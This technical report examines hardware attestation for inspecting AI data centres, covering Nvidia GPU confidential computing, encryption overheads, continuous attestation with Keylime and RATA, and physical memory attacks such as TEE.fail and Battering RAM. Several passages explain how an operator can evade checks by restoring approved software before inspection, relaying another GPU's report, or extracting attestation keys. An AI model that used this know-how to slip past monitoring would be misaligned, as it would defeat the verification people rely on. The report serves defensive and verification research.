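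Joint attestation also means that a second vendor's hardware has to be sound. An experimental design from Microsoft and Graphcore avoids this. It gives Graphcore's AI accelerator, the IPU, its own root of trust and encryption circuits, so that several parties can train a model together without a TEE on the CPU. Its designers reported a slowdown of less than 5 per cent, but on a development board rather than in a commercial service.

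### Weak points between the CPU and the GPU

After attestation, commands and data still travel between the CPU and the GPU over PCIe, a connection the host can observe and interfere with. On the H100, the sender encrypts or signs the data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, where the receiver collects it. Gu and colleagues identified six paths that data takes and looked for leaks on each.

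Researchers found that Nvidia had protected the contents of most messages but left some of the coordinating information exposed. They attribute this to Nvidia adding encryption to many existing software components that were not designed for it. The clearest case is the channel for commands to the GPU System Processor, where the driver encrypts each command but not the markers that show which command comes next. Someone who controls the host can follow the activity and might be able to make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands.

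Memory erasure has a similar weakness. The driver signs its erase commands, so the host cannot alter them unnoticed. But the Secure Processor can only decrypt, not encrypt, and its completion signal travels unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it. The study also found that large transfers on one channel take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. The most important path, which carries the user's own models and data, remains unknown because its software is closed.

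These findings mean that a GPU can pass attestation and then, under a hostile host, depart from the approved software's intended behavior. None of them lets an attacker forge a report, though others have done so by different means. Gu and colleagues reported all of the findings to Nvidia. They tested a single GPU with two driver versions and left out attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

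### From one GPU to a rack

Large models need many GPUs, so an inspector needs evidence about the connections between them. In Hopper servers, NVLink connects the GPUs through switch chips. Nvidia's software for Hopper at first allowed a confidential virtual machine only one GPU. Nvidia later introduced a mode that protects eight GPUs and four switches together and attests all of them. To save time, the GPUs in this mode do not encrypt the traffic they exchange over NVLink, so an owner-operator, or anyone else with physical access, may be able to read or alter it by tapping the links or switches.

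The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Nvidia has also designed it to work without bounce buffers by using two newer standards. TDISP admits a device such as a GPU into the virtual machine's protected area, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Software support has taken longer. Gu and colleagues note that Blackwell GPUs still used bounce buffers with version 590 of Nvidia's driver, and that Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026.

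Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that speed is nearly the same with encryption as without it.

Nvidia has also extended SPDM attestation to recent network cards and the switch chip for the newest version of NVLink, so it is becoming easier for an inspector to get evidence on each part of the server. On some boards, according to Nvidia, the management controller collects measurements from security chips that guard the CPU's startup firmware, the switches and the controller itself. The controller is then the lead attester, and it could leave a part out of the evidence. Each part also needs its own reference values. An IETF wiki page shows Nvidia issuing separate manifests for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions,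 network cards and switches, so an inspector has to maintain a list of approved versions for every type of part in the rack.

### What the encryption costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai measured how much confidential computing slows down a server. They ran each workload with it on and off, using the same disks and the same machine, which had two Intel processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They did not test whether the protection works.

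In the table, a token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. The figures for training are increases in time per step, and those for the other workloads are losses of throughput.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | Under 1% at varying load; up to 6.5% with long inputs and outputs |
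| Answering requests, Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering requests, MiniMax-M2.7 (mixture of experts), 2,048 output tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| The same model, 256 output tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% |
| Training a dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| The same, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

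Most of the cost on a single GPU comes from sending it commands and from waiting for results. Without protection, each command takes 3.45 microseconds to send, and with it 15.7 microseconds. In one test with standard serving software, the CPU sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the expected delay per step was

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands once and having the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The other large loss occurred because protected mode forced the software to wait for each result before continuing. Modified software avoids this wait too.

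With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic also reduces the bandwidth for direct transfers by 11 to 18 per cent. This gives training a higher overhead than answering requests, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every training step. Asad and Grunseid put the training overhead at about 10 to 13 per cent, but that range excludes their own 8-bit run.

A large Qwen model lost 1.0 to 7.5 per cent of its throughput in Nvidia's tests on its newer B300 GPUs. The company advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, which only two of the fourteen test settings reached.

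All these figures come from single servers. In protected mode, a network card cannot read the GPU's memory directly, so data for another server has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. It is therefore still unknown how much protected mode slows the largest training runs, which span many servers and would matter most to an inspector.

Producing the signed report seems to add little overhead. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to later requests. Repeated checks would add some work, and Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation. Protected mode also limits what an inspector can observe, because Nvidia disables detailed profiling of the GPU's work so that nobody can use the readings to infer secret data. An inspector who wants both a protected GPU and a detailed record of its activity would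 need Nvidia to provide a secure way to obtain that record.

### Closed firmware and open alternatives

In the terms of RFC 9334, Nvidia is the endorser that certifies each GPU, the provider of the reference values and, when a customer uses its online service, the verifier. Nvidia also writes the firmware, so a pass means that its firmware matches its own records. Outsiders can check very little of how this works inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor produces the report, because a talk by Nvidia staff named the Foundation Security Processor and the company's patents named the Secure Processor. They think the difference does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

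The dependence on Nvidia's online service also creates practical problems. Intel warns that its own service cannot issue a joint result if Nvidia's is slow or unavailable, and that the nonce may expire during the wait. Intel offers local verification of GPU evidence, but the local verifier still gets the reference manifests and the certificates' revocation status from Nvidia. An inspectorate could store the manifests, which Nvidia signs, but a stored revocation status soon goes out of date. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificates last until the year 9999, but the manifests' certificates expire in late 2027, so Nvidia would have to keep renewing those for as long as inspectors wanted to check the machine.

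This may be acceptable to a company protecting its own data, since it already trusts Nvidia enough to buy the chips. It is harder to accept in an agreement between the United States and China, where one side would depend on a company under the other's jurisdiction. The Trusted Computing Group suggests two ways to reduce the trust that customers must place in closed software. Independent auditors could examine each version once for all customers, and vendors could enter each release in a public log that nobody can alter. The log would make it hard to install a special version in secret, though it would not prove that anyone had read the code.

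Two projects go further and publish the circuit designs and firmware of the root of trust itself. Google and the non-profit company lowRISC announced OpenTitan in 2019. It began as a design for a separate security chip, which could do the same job as the Microchip part on some Nvidia boards. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip, such as a CPU or GPU. It holds the device's secret, measures the first firmware to run, derives keys from both and signs the measurements, much as the H100's closed circuits do.

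Caliptra also addresses the risk that somebody copies the chip's secret at the factory. After delivery, the owner can burn random data into the fuses, and the chip derives a second identity from the factory secret and this data. A thief who has only the factory secret cannot reproduce that identity. This protects an honest owner, but an inspector who suspects the owner would have to supervise the procedure, because the owner could otherwise keep a copy of the random data.

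An open design removes only part of the dependence on the vendor. The manufacturer still certifies each chip's identity, and most GPU firmware lies outside the root of trust, so a vendor could adopt Caliptra and keep the rest of its firmware closed. Publishing a design also does not show that the factory followed it. To confirm that, inspectors would have to examine randomly chosen finished chips in a laboratory, which destroys them.

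## From a single report to continuous attestation

A signed report describes a machine only at the moment of measurement. An operator can pass an inspection, load different software, and restore the approved version before the next inspection. Malicious software can also enter an honest operator's server, run, and delete itself between inspections.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure energy use across a city. Someone could install software that sends false readings, then put the approved software back just before the scheduled check. Keeping the schedule secret may not help, because malicious software on the device can erase itself when the verifier's request arrives.

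Server processors have a similar problem. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a cloud provider can patch a processor's microcode, its lowest-level software, while the machine is running, but the reports do not show the patch until the provider restarts the component that signs them. The protected virtual machine gets no notice that it should request a new report, either then or after a live migration, in which the provider moves it to another physical machine without stopping it. A customer who relies on an earlier report may therefore have evidence about a different machine from the one now in use.

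Vendors call three methods "continuous." Frequent re-attestation repeats the challenge and response. An append-only log records each program as the machine loads it, and the verifier reads the log at every check. Change-recording hardware stores the time of any change to the protected code. If someone makes a change and then undoes it, re-attestation detects it only if a check occurs in between, but the log and the hardware keep a trace for the next check.

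### How often to check

Suppose that a change lasts for a time *d* and that somebody can undo it without trace. The verifier checks at random moments, on average *r* times per unit of time. The expected number of checks during the change is *r* × *d*, and the probability that no check falls within it is exp(−*r* × *d*). Therefore

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−*r* × *d*)

| Duration of the change | One check a day on average | One an hour | One every ten minutes |
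|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 15% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 1 day | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

For a 95 per cent chance of catching a two-hour change, the verifier has to check about every 40 minutes.

These figures assume that the check times are independent of one another and unknown to the attacker, and that each check takes a new measurement instead of repeating one from startup. They also assume that the attacker cannot undo the change between the arrival of the request and the measurement. If restoring the approved software takes less time than the verifier allows for an answer, the true probability of detection may be close to zero however often it checks.

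Repeated or widespread changes are easier to catch, because *d* is the total time during which a check would fail. An operator who diverts one server for two hours every night accumulates 60 hours in a month, and one random check a day has a 92 per cent chance of detecting this. If the operator alters 100 servers for the same two hours on one night, the chance is over 99.9 per cent if the verifier times each server's check separately, but only 8 per cent if it checks all the servers in a single sweep. Random checks are therefore much better at finding a long training run on many machines than a ten-minute theft of model weights from one.

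A predictable schedule removes this advantage. If the check comes at noon every day, an attacker can start at 12:01 and run the altered software for more than 23 hours with no risk of detection. A daily check at a fixed hour unknown to the attacker would catch a two-hour change with probability 2/24 (8.3 per cent), slightly better than random timing. But the machine receives every request, so its operator could learn the hour within a few days. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service runs integrity checks daily or on demand, and an inspector would have to request the on-demand checks at irregular times.

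Varying the interval within limits solves only part of the problem. If the verifier always waits between 30 and 90 minutes, no check can occur in the 30 minutes after the previous one. The formula assumes that the time since the last check gives no information about when the next will come, so a second check sometimes has to follow almost immediately.

A verifier can also run the check when a particular event occurs. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted background program that hashes an application when the application calls code inside an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave proceeds only if the evidence is acceptable. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a roadside unit that communicates with vehicles. When somebody altered one of the unit's protected files, the next measurement detected the change before the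 unit could carry out the command that the file would have influenced. In a data centre, the owner of a model could require a fresh report each time a server requests the key to the model's weights. Event-based checks shorten the time between the last check and a sensitive action, but they do not cover what the server does afterwards.

### A log of everything the machine loads

The append-only log relies on a register in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), of the same kind that a measured boot uses. The extend operation hashes each new measurement together with the register's current value and stores the result as the register's new value.

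Suppose a server loads a driver, a monitoring agent and then an unapproved program, with measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. Starting from a fixed value *R*₀, the register takes the values

*R*₁ = H(*R*₀ ‖ *m*₁), *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂), *R*₃ = H(*R*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

The log is an ordinary list that an administrator can edit. If somebody deletes the third entry, the verifier calculates *R*₂ from the shortened list, but the TPM has signed *R*₃. The attacker cannot set the register back to *R*₂ without restarting the machine. As Keylime's *Attestation Security* explains, the verifier can therefore check the whole log since startup against one signed hash.

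On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel first proposed in 2004, writes the log. When a program starts or reads a file that the policy covers, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to the log and extends the TPM register. A policy can include drivers, so IMA can supply evidence about the Nvidia kernel driver, which the GPU's report omits.

Keylime is an open-source system that collects and checks these logs across many machines. A typical check goes as follows.

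1. When a machine joins, a server called the registrar confirms that its attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.
2. The verifier sends a nonce to the Keylime agent on the machine.
3. The agent returns the log, together with the register value and nonce signed by the TPM.
4. The verifier checks the signature and recalculates the register value from the log.
5. It looks up every entry that the policy covers in an allowlist, which holds the reference values for approved files.

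According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a file that is missing from the allowlist puts the machine into a failed state. The record can also show the cause. In the roadside experiment, the verifier reported that a file was not in the allowlist, so staff could start with that file. The operator can have Keylime raise an alert or withdraw the keys that the server uses for its network and disks, which isolates the server.

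If an unapproved program runs for two minutes and stops, its entry remains in the log, and the next check will find it whether that check comes after ten minutes or ten hours. Checking more often therefore only shortens the delay before discovery. An attacker can clear the register by restarting the machine, but a TPM 2.0 signature also covers a restart counter, so the verifier can notice an unexplained restart and ask what the machine ran before it.

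Checking the log adds little work. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested Keylime on rented physical servers by running a script that was not on the list. Keylime could detect the violation from the log and the signature in under one second, though the total delay also includes the wait for the next check. In the same study, IMA caused no noticeable slowdown when the Linux kernel was compiled, a task that opens a very large number of files. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which uses the same approach to detect cheating in computer games, reports that the first check with Keylime takes about 12 seconds and later ones take under three.

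### What the log misses

IMA hashes files when programs load or read them, but it does not inspect a program's memory afterwards. It also usually logs a file only once unless the file changes. Operators often set the verifier to ignore certain directories to avoid false alarms. An attacker can then run a program from an ignored directory and move it elsewhere on the same file system, where running it again adds no log entry. Similarly, if a server ran an old, vulnerable version of a program before an update, somebody can run that version again after the update without adding an entry.

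Scripts are another weakness, which is important on AI servers because much of the training code is in Python. When a user passes a script to an interpreter such as Python, a common IMA policy records the interpreter but not the script. By early 2025, Linux developers had added a way for an interpreter to have the kernel check a script before running it, which allows IMA to measure the script too. This works only in interpreters that have adopted the feature.

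Keylime also points out that the TPM does not check which program sends it a measurement. Any program with access can therefore add entries to the log, though it cannot remove any. A false entry does little to hide an unapproved file, but it means the log does not prove a file's current state.

The largest dependence is on the kernel. *PDRIMA* (2025), which proposes a monitor for the protected part of Arm processors, notes that IMA and its many extensions all need a correct kernel and inherit its weaknesses. An attacker who takes over a running kernel can stop it from recording anything more. Sasaki and colleagues assume in their design that nobody can modify the kernel after startup. That may be reasonable for a company's ordinary users, but an inspector could not assume it of an owner-operator who controls the whole machine.

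In a rented virtual machine, the TPM may be software that the cloud provider runs. Keylime warns that such a machine typically has no hardware root of trust comparable to a physical server's, so the customer depends on the provider's whole infrastructure. No certification programme covers virtual TPMs, so the customer usually has only the provider's assurance that the TPM meets its specification.

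### Hardware that records the last change

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose a small circuit called RATA that closes the gap for program memory on simple devices. The circuit monitors the signals that the processor and other components use to write to memory. When anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a location that software can read but cannot change. The attestation covers this location along with the program, so the verifier learns what the memory contains and when it was last written.

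To find out whether the software has stayed the same since a time *t*₀, the verifier requires that

time of last change < *t*₀

and that the memory matches the reference value. A single report can then cover an hour or a year. Malicious software cannot cover its tracks by deleting itself, because the deletion is another write and updates the stored time. Reprogramming the device through a cable requires a restart, which also updates it.

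Many small devices have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA stores the verifier's challenge in place of the time. The circuit replaces the stored challenge with the new one only if the program has changed since the last check. A stored challenge from three weeks ago therefore shows that nobody has modified the program since that check. The device has to authenticate every request, because malicious software could otherwise send it an old challenge and make a recent change look old.

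The designers state the security claim as a game. The attacker controls all the software on the device and wins by producing a report that the verifier accepts even though the program memory differed from the approved version at some moment after *t*₀. They prove that an attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of winning, provided that VRASED, the attestation scheme beneath RATA, is secure. They also used a model checker, which tests a design against logical rules in every state the design can reach, to confirm that the circuit obeys the rules the proof depends on.

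In the prototype, based on a Texas Instruments microcontroller, RATA and VRASED together needed less than 5 per cent more logic and registers than the unmodified processor. RATA also saves time when the verifier already knows the contents of the memory, because the device then has to attest only the stored time or challenge. For 8 kilobytes of program memory, this takes about 50 milliseconds, compared with one second for a full check, according to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024).

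Frequent checks would be a very expensive way to get the same guarantee. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues consider malicious software that needs one million processor cycles to infect a device, do its work and disappear. A full check of 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles. To leave no opening, the device could do less than one million cycles of useful work between checks, so the share left for that work would be below

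1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22 per cent

The device would spend almost 80 per cent of its time checking itself. Checking at random intervals does not avoid this overhead if the aim is to catch every infection, because even the longest interval must be shorter than the fastest attack.

RATA also helps against malicious software that moves between devices to avoid inspection. Suppose three devices last changed at 9.00, 9.20 and 9.45, and the verifier sends its requests at 10.00, 10.01 and 10.02. If all three reports pass, all three devices were in an approved state from 9.45 to 10.00, so the malicious software could not have been on any of them during that time. In general, the common period runs from the latest change to the earliest request. The same evidence about a rack of servers would be useful to an inspector, because an operator could otherwise shift forbidden work from one server to another just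 before the checks.

RATA as it stands does not provide such evidence for AI accelerators. It targets microcontrollers with one processor core and about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, and its security claim does not cover attackers who tamper with the hardware. An accelerator also loads new programs constantly, so the last change to its main memory would nearly always be recent and of no use to the verifier. The idea seems better suited to firmware, which rarely changes between updates. A chip maker could perhaps apply it to the small security processors that start a GPU, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues did not test this.

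### Attacks that change no stored code

An attacker can make an approved program misbehave without altering the program. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters but accepts a longer message. The excess can overwrite the addresses where the processor continues after each function. The attacker chooses new addresses that make the processor run fragments of the program's own code in a harmful order. The files and the program memory stay the same, so a hash, an IMA log and RATA would all give a normal result.

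Control-flow attestation addresses these attacks by recording the path that the processor takes through the program. *SoK* (2024), a survey of methods for protecting running software, describes it as a last line of defence, since it is hard to prevent every such attack. The device logs the destination of each jump, branch and return, and authenticates the log. The verifier has a copy of the program and checks whether the program could legitimately take the recorded path. It rejects the run if a function returned to an address it was not called from.

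De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe several versions of control-flow attestation. C-FLAT and LiteHAX are intended for relatively powerful embedded devices, such as the Raspberry Pi. Tiny-CFA suits microcontrollers because it is implemented mostly in software. Before a program is installed, a tool inserts instructions that log each change in control flow and stop the program from overwriting the log. Tiny-CFA relies on APEX, a hardware design that proves that specific code ran from beginning to end without interruption and produced the stated output. Ordinary attestation is still necessary because an attacker could otherwise remove the logging instructions.

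Some attacks do not change the program's path. An attacker might overwrite a stored limit, so the program takes its usual steps with the wrong number. Data-flow attestation can detect this. DIALED, one such system, logs the program's inputs as well as its path, so the verifier can run the same program on the same inputs and compare the results.

The logs would be enormous on a server. If one processor core made 500 million jumps a second and each took 8 bytes to record, the log would grow by 4 gigabytes a second. A server has dozens of cores, and a GPU runs thousands of threads at once. Control-flow attestation therefore looks practical in a data centre only for small and critical programs, such as the one that collects evidence for the verifier. For everything else, operators have to rely on finding and fixing the programming errors that make these attacks possible.

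### Updates and missed reports

Operators of large fleets install updates constantly, and each update changes some measurements. The verifier needs the new reference values before the first machine installs the update, or that machine will fail attestation. The verifier also has to accept the old values for a few days, because not all machines update at once. If it keeps accepting them after that, an attacker can reinstall an old version with known flaws. Keylime describes successful attacks of this kind on Secure Boot, which lets a machine start only signed software. Attackers installed an old bootloader that still had a valid signature, and vendors could not easily revoke the signing key without stopping many other machines from starting. Keylime therefore recommends checking the bootloader's hash against a list of current versions.

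A verifier needs a separate result for missing evidence. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* argues that a verifier limited to pass and fail cannot distinguish an altered machine from one whose evidence is old. Banks and colleagues found that most protocols treat a device that does not respond as compromised, and this rule has the same defect. A third result, such as "out of date", allows the operator to restrict a server or request new evidence before treating it as compromised.

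The append-only log makes lost connections less of a problem. If a server loses its connection for three hours and comes back without restarting, its log should show what it loaded in the meantime. If it restarted, the record of those hours is gone, and an inspector has reason to ask for an explanation. Re-attestation alone does not distinguish between the two cases.

The method also affects which side should start each exchange. Keylime originally had the verifier contact every machine, which required each machine to accept incoming connections. Many companies regard this as an unacceptable security risk, and Keylime's developers have planned an alternative in which the machines contact the verifier. If a machine starts the exchange, whoever controls the machine can predict when it will happen. This matters little with an append-only log, but it would defeat random checks.

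### Credentials that lapse

When a server fails a check, the operator can revoke its keys, but the instruction has to reach every system that accepts them. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem. The server receives a certificate or key that is valid for a short period, such as one hour, and has to present fresh evidence to get the next one. If it fails the check or sends no evidence, its access ends when the current credential expires.

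A credential's lifetime limits both how long a compromised server can continue and how long the rest of the fleet can operate without the verifier. If credentials last 60 minutes, servers renew them every 30, and the verifier breaks down, the first servers lose access after 30 minutes and the last after 60, although nothing is wrong with any of them. Keylime counts a false failure as a successful attack for a related reason, since an attacker who can cause one may set off further failures across a network.

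An expiring credential constrains a server only if the server needs it to access something. A company can require one for access to its network, data or models. But an operator under inspection runs the network and owns the data, so it can reconnect a server whose credential has expired. An inspector would need the chip itself to require a valid credential to operate, or would have to treat an expired credential as a reason for a visit.

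### False alarms

Even a very reliable check produces many false alarms in a large fleet. If a verifier checks 100,000 devices once a day and one check in 10,000 fails without good cause, it will raise ten false alarms a day, or about 300 a month. If attackers compromise one device a month, only about one alarm in 300 is genuine. Checking every hour would raise the chance of catching a two-hour change from 8 to 86 per cent, but at the same error rate it would produce 240 false alarms a day. This is a strong practical argument for the append-only log, which can catch a brief change without such frequent checks.

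The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. Operators do not seem to have published measured rates for large fleets, and the figures for timed checksums, such as Pioneer's 5 rejections in 60 honest answers at one location, are a poor guide to the rate for signed reports. The causes of false failures are better known. According to Sasaki and colleagues' summary of a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, unexpected operating-system updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation. The study also found five weaknesses that allowed attackers to escape detection by IMA. Generating the verifier's policy dynamically reduced both problems. Faulty hardware can also cause false failures, as it did when repairs to the memory of some Hopper GPUs changed their measurements.

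False alarms are especially disruptive during training, because the servers in a large run work in step and the loss of one can halt the others. With 2,000 servers, hourly checks and the same error rate, disconnecting every server that fails a check would interrupt the run about five times a day. Repeating the check before acting removes most random errors. If errors were independent, two in a row would occur only once in 100 million pairs of checks. But an update missing from the allowlist will fail every time, on every server that installs it. An inspection agreement would therefore have to require operators to submit new versions for approval before installing them, with a faster procedure for urgent security fixes.

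## How attestation has been defeated

Someone who steals a copy of a device's attestation key can forge its attestation reports, and checking the device more often does not prevent this. Since 2024, researchers have broken the attestation of server processors with equipment costing between about $10 and $1,000. In 2026, another team showed how to forge reports from an older AMD processor without opening the server.

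### Reading encrypted memory

A server's processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory modules. An attacker can record this traffic by placing an interposer between a module and its slot, but the recording contains only ciphertext, so the attacker has to find a weakness in the encryption.

As Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains, current processors have such a weakness because their memory encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends on three things:

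ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The encryption doesn't change with time, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext twice. If a memory location always holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer at that location without knowing the encryption key. Cryptographic programs often fetch values from a small table in an order that depends on a private key, so an observer who recognises repeated ciphertexts may be able to work out that private key.

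In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this weakness in servers with DDR5, the newest type of server memory. They observed the memory bus for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They consider the attack within reach of hobbyists. The figure does not include the research behind the attack, but others would not have to repeat all of that work because the researchers have released the interposer's schematics, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

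The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an account in which the attack takes three minutes. An intruder with stolen credentials cannot reach the memory slots, and a technician may not control the kernel, but an owner-operator can do both.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that underpins all attestation on an Intel machine. The machine had the status "UpToDate", meaning Intel considered it fully patched. The key belongs to the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small program that uses it to certify the machine's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. The program runs on the main processor, so its data passes through ordinary memory. With the key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents, for software running without protection.

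The result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. Zen 5 can hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device attached to the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. This was a serious breach of that machine's secrecy, but it did not expose the key AMD's processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

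### A genuine GPU in another computer

Chuang and colleagues then used the forged Intel reports against Nvidia's attestation. They targeted dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines.

A GPU's report does not show which computer the GPU is in, so the verifier relies on the CPU's report to connect the GPU to approved software. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the verifier can no longer trust that connection. The researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, in a relay attack. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection.

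The researchers did not extract the GPU's own key, so they could not have changed the firmware measurements in the GPU's report, and they needed a genuine GPU to produce it. An inspector who receives such a report still learns that a particular GPU exists and was running approved firmware. By recording device identifiers, the inspector could also notice if one GPU was used to produce reports for hundreds of servers. But the inspector loses all evidence about the software that sends work to the GPU.

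The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps the contents of its contracts private. All of Secret's validating machines share one master key, which they hold inside SGX enclaves. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They did not need to forge a report. The owner of an AI model would face the same risk if every attested server received the same key to the model's weights, because the weights would then be only as secure as the least protected server.

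### Cheaper interposers and false memory sizes

TEE.fail followed three related attacks on memory. BadRAM became public in December 2024, and WireTap and Battering RAM in autumn 2025.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Use beyond the attacked machine | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | Access to protected memory on AMD servers, and false SEV-SNP attestation | Each machine needs its own altered module | Yes, in firmware |
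| WireTap | A server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's SGX attestation key | Yes, through the stolen key | No |
| Battering RAM | A server's motherboard, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Reading and writing of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Yes on Intel, if the attacker takes the attestation key | No |
| TEE.fail | A server with DDR5 memory, and its kernel | Under $1,000 | The key that certifies Intel's attestation keys, and programs' secrets on AMD | Yes on Intel, through the stolen key | No |

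SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a passive interposer, which only observes, like the one in TEE.fail. BadRAM and Battering RAM instead change how the processor reaches its memory. At startup, each memory module reports its size to the processor. In BadRAM, the module reports a false size, so two addresses lead to the same physical location. The processor protects one of these addresses, but the attacker can use the other.

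The altered information is stored in a small chip on the module. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes the attack as needing one-time physical access. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an administrator can also carry it out through software if the module does not lock this information. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released firmware for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. The firmware checks for duplicate addresses at startup, and a field in the attestation report shows that the check finished and found none. A verifier has to read this field, because a valid signature alone does not show that the check took place.

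Battering RAM avoids the new check because its interposer can create the duplicate addresses while the server is running, after the startup check has passed (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). This is another case of the check-to-use gap, here between the processor and its own memory. KU Leuven, the university where much of the work took place, says that the attack leaves no trace and that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out.

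Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, which adds a cryptographic check on memory contents, as extra protection against duplicate addresses. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but not on the third-generation machines where WireTap and Battering RAM worked. It is unlikely to stop TEE.fail on the newer machines, because the interposer only reads the traffic and doesn't change anything an integrity check could detect.

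### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation, and so does its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which responds to Battering RAM.

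Intel and AMD published these limits in advance. Intel stated in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD's 2020 paper on SEV-SNP lists similar exclusions. The limits are reasonable for many customers. For example, a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud provider mainly fears intruders and dishonest administrators, and the provider has guards, locked rooms and a reputation to protect.

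The reply is much weaker when the verifier distrusts the operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that one company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The security model assumes that this company might attack through the hypervisor but will not attack the hardware. That may be reasonable for a customer worried about outsiders, since someone who breaks into the hypervisor does not get into the building, but an inspector has no grounds to assume it when the party under suspicion employs the guards and technicians. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a home machine that passes attestation.

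The limits also affect GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model assumes that attackers may have physical access to the host, watch the CPU-GPU connection, and even remove the GPU. But the GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine, and the makers of the CPU that protects this machine exclude memory interposers from their threat model. An inspector therefore has to apply the narrowest threat model in the chain.

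The need for physical access does not by itself determine whether a vendor will fix a flaw. AMD patched BadRAM, which requires physical access in many cases, and entered it in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Firmware could detect that attack, and some administrators could carry it out remotely. Intel declined to create a CVE entry for WireTap or Battering RAM. An inspector may therefore see an attestation status of "UpToDate" on a machine that is open to a known and cheap attack. Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, which leaves the problem with the inspector.

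### Faults and flawed signatures

Attackers can also extract a processor's keys through its startup code. On AMD servers, a small separate core called the AMD Secure Processor starts first and checks the signatures on its firmware. It also produces the attestation reports.

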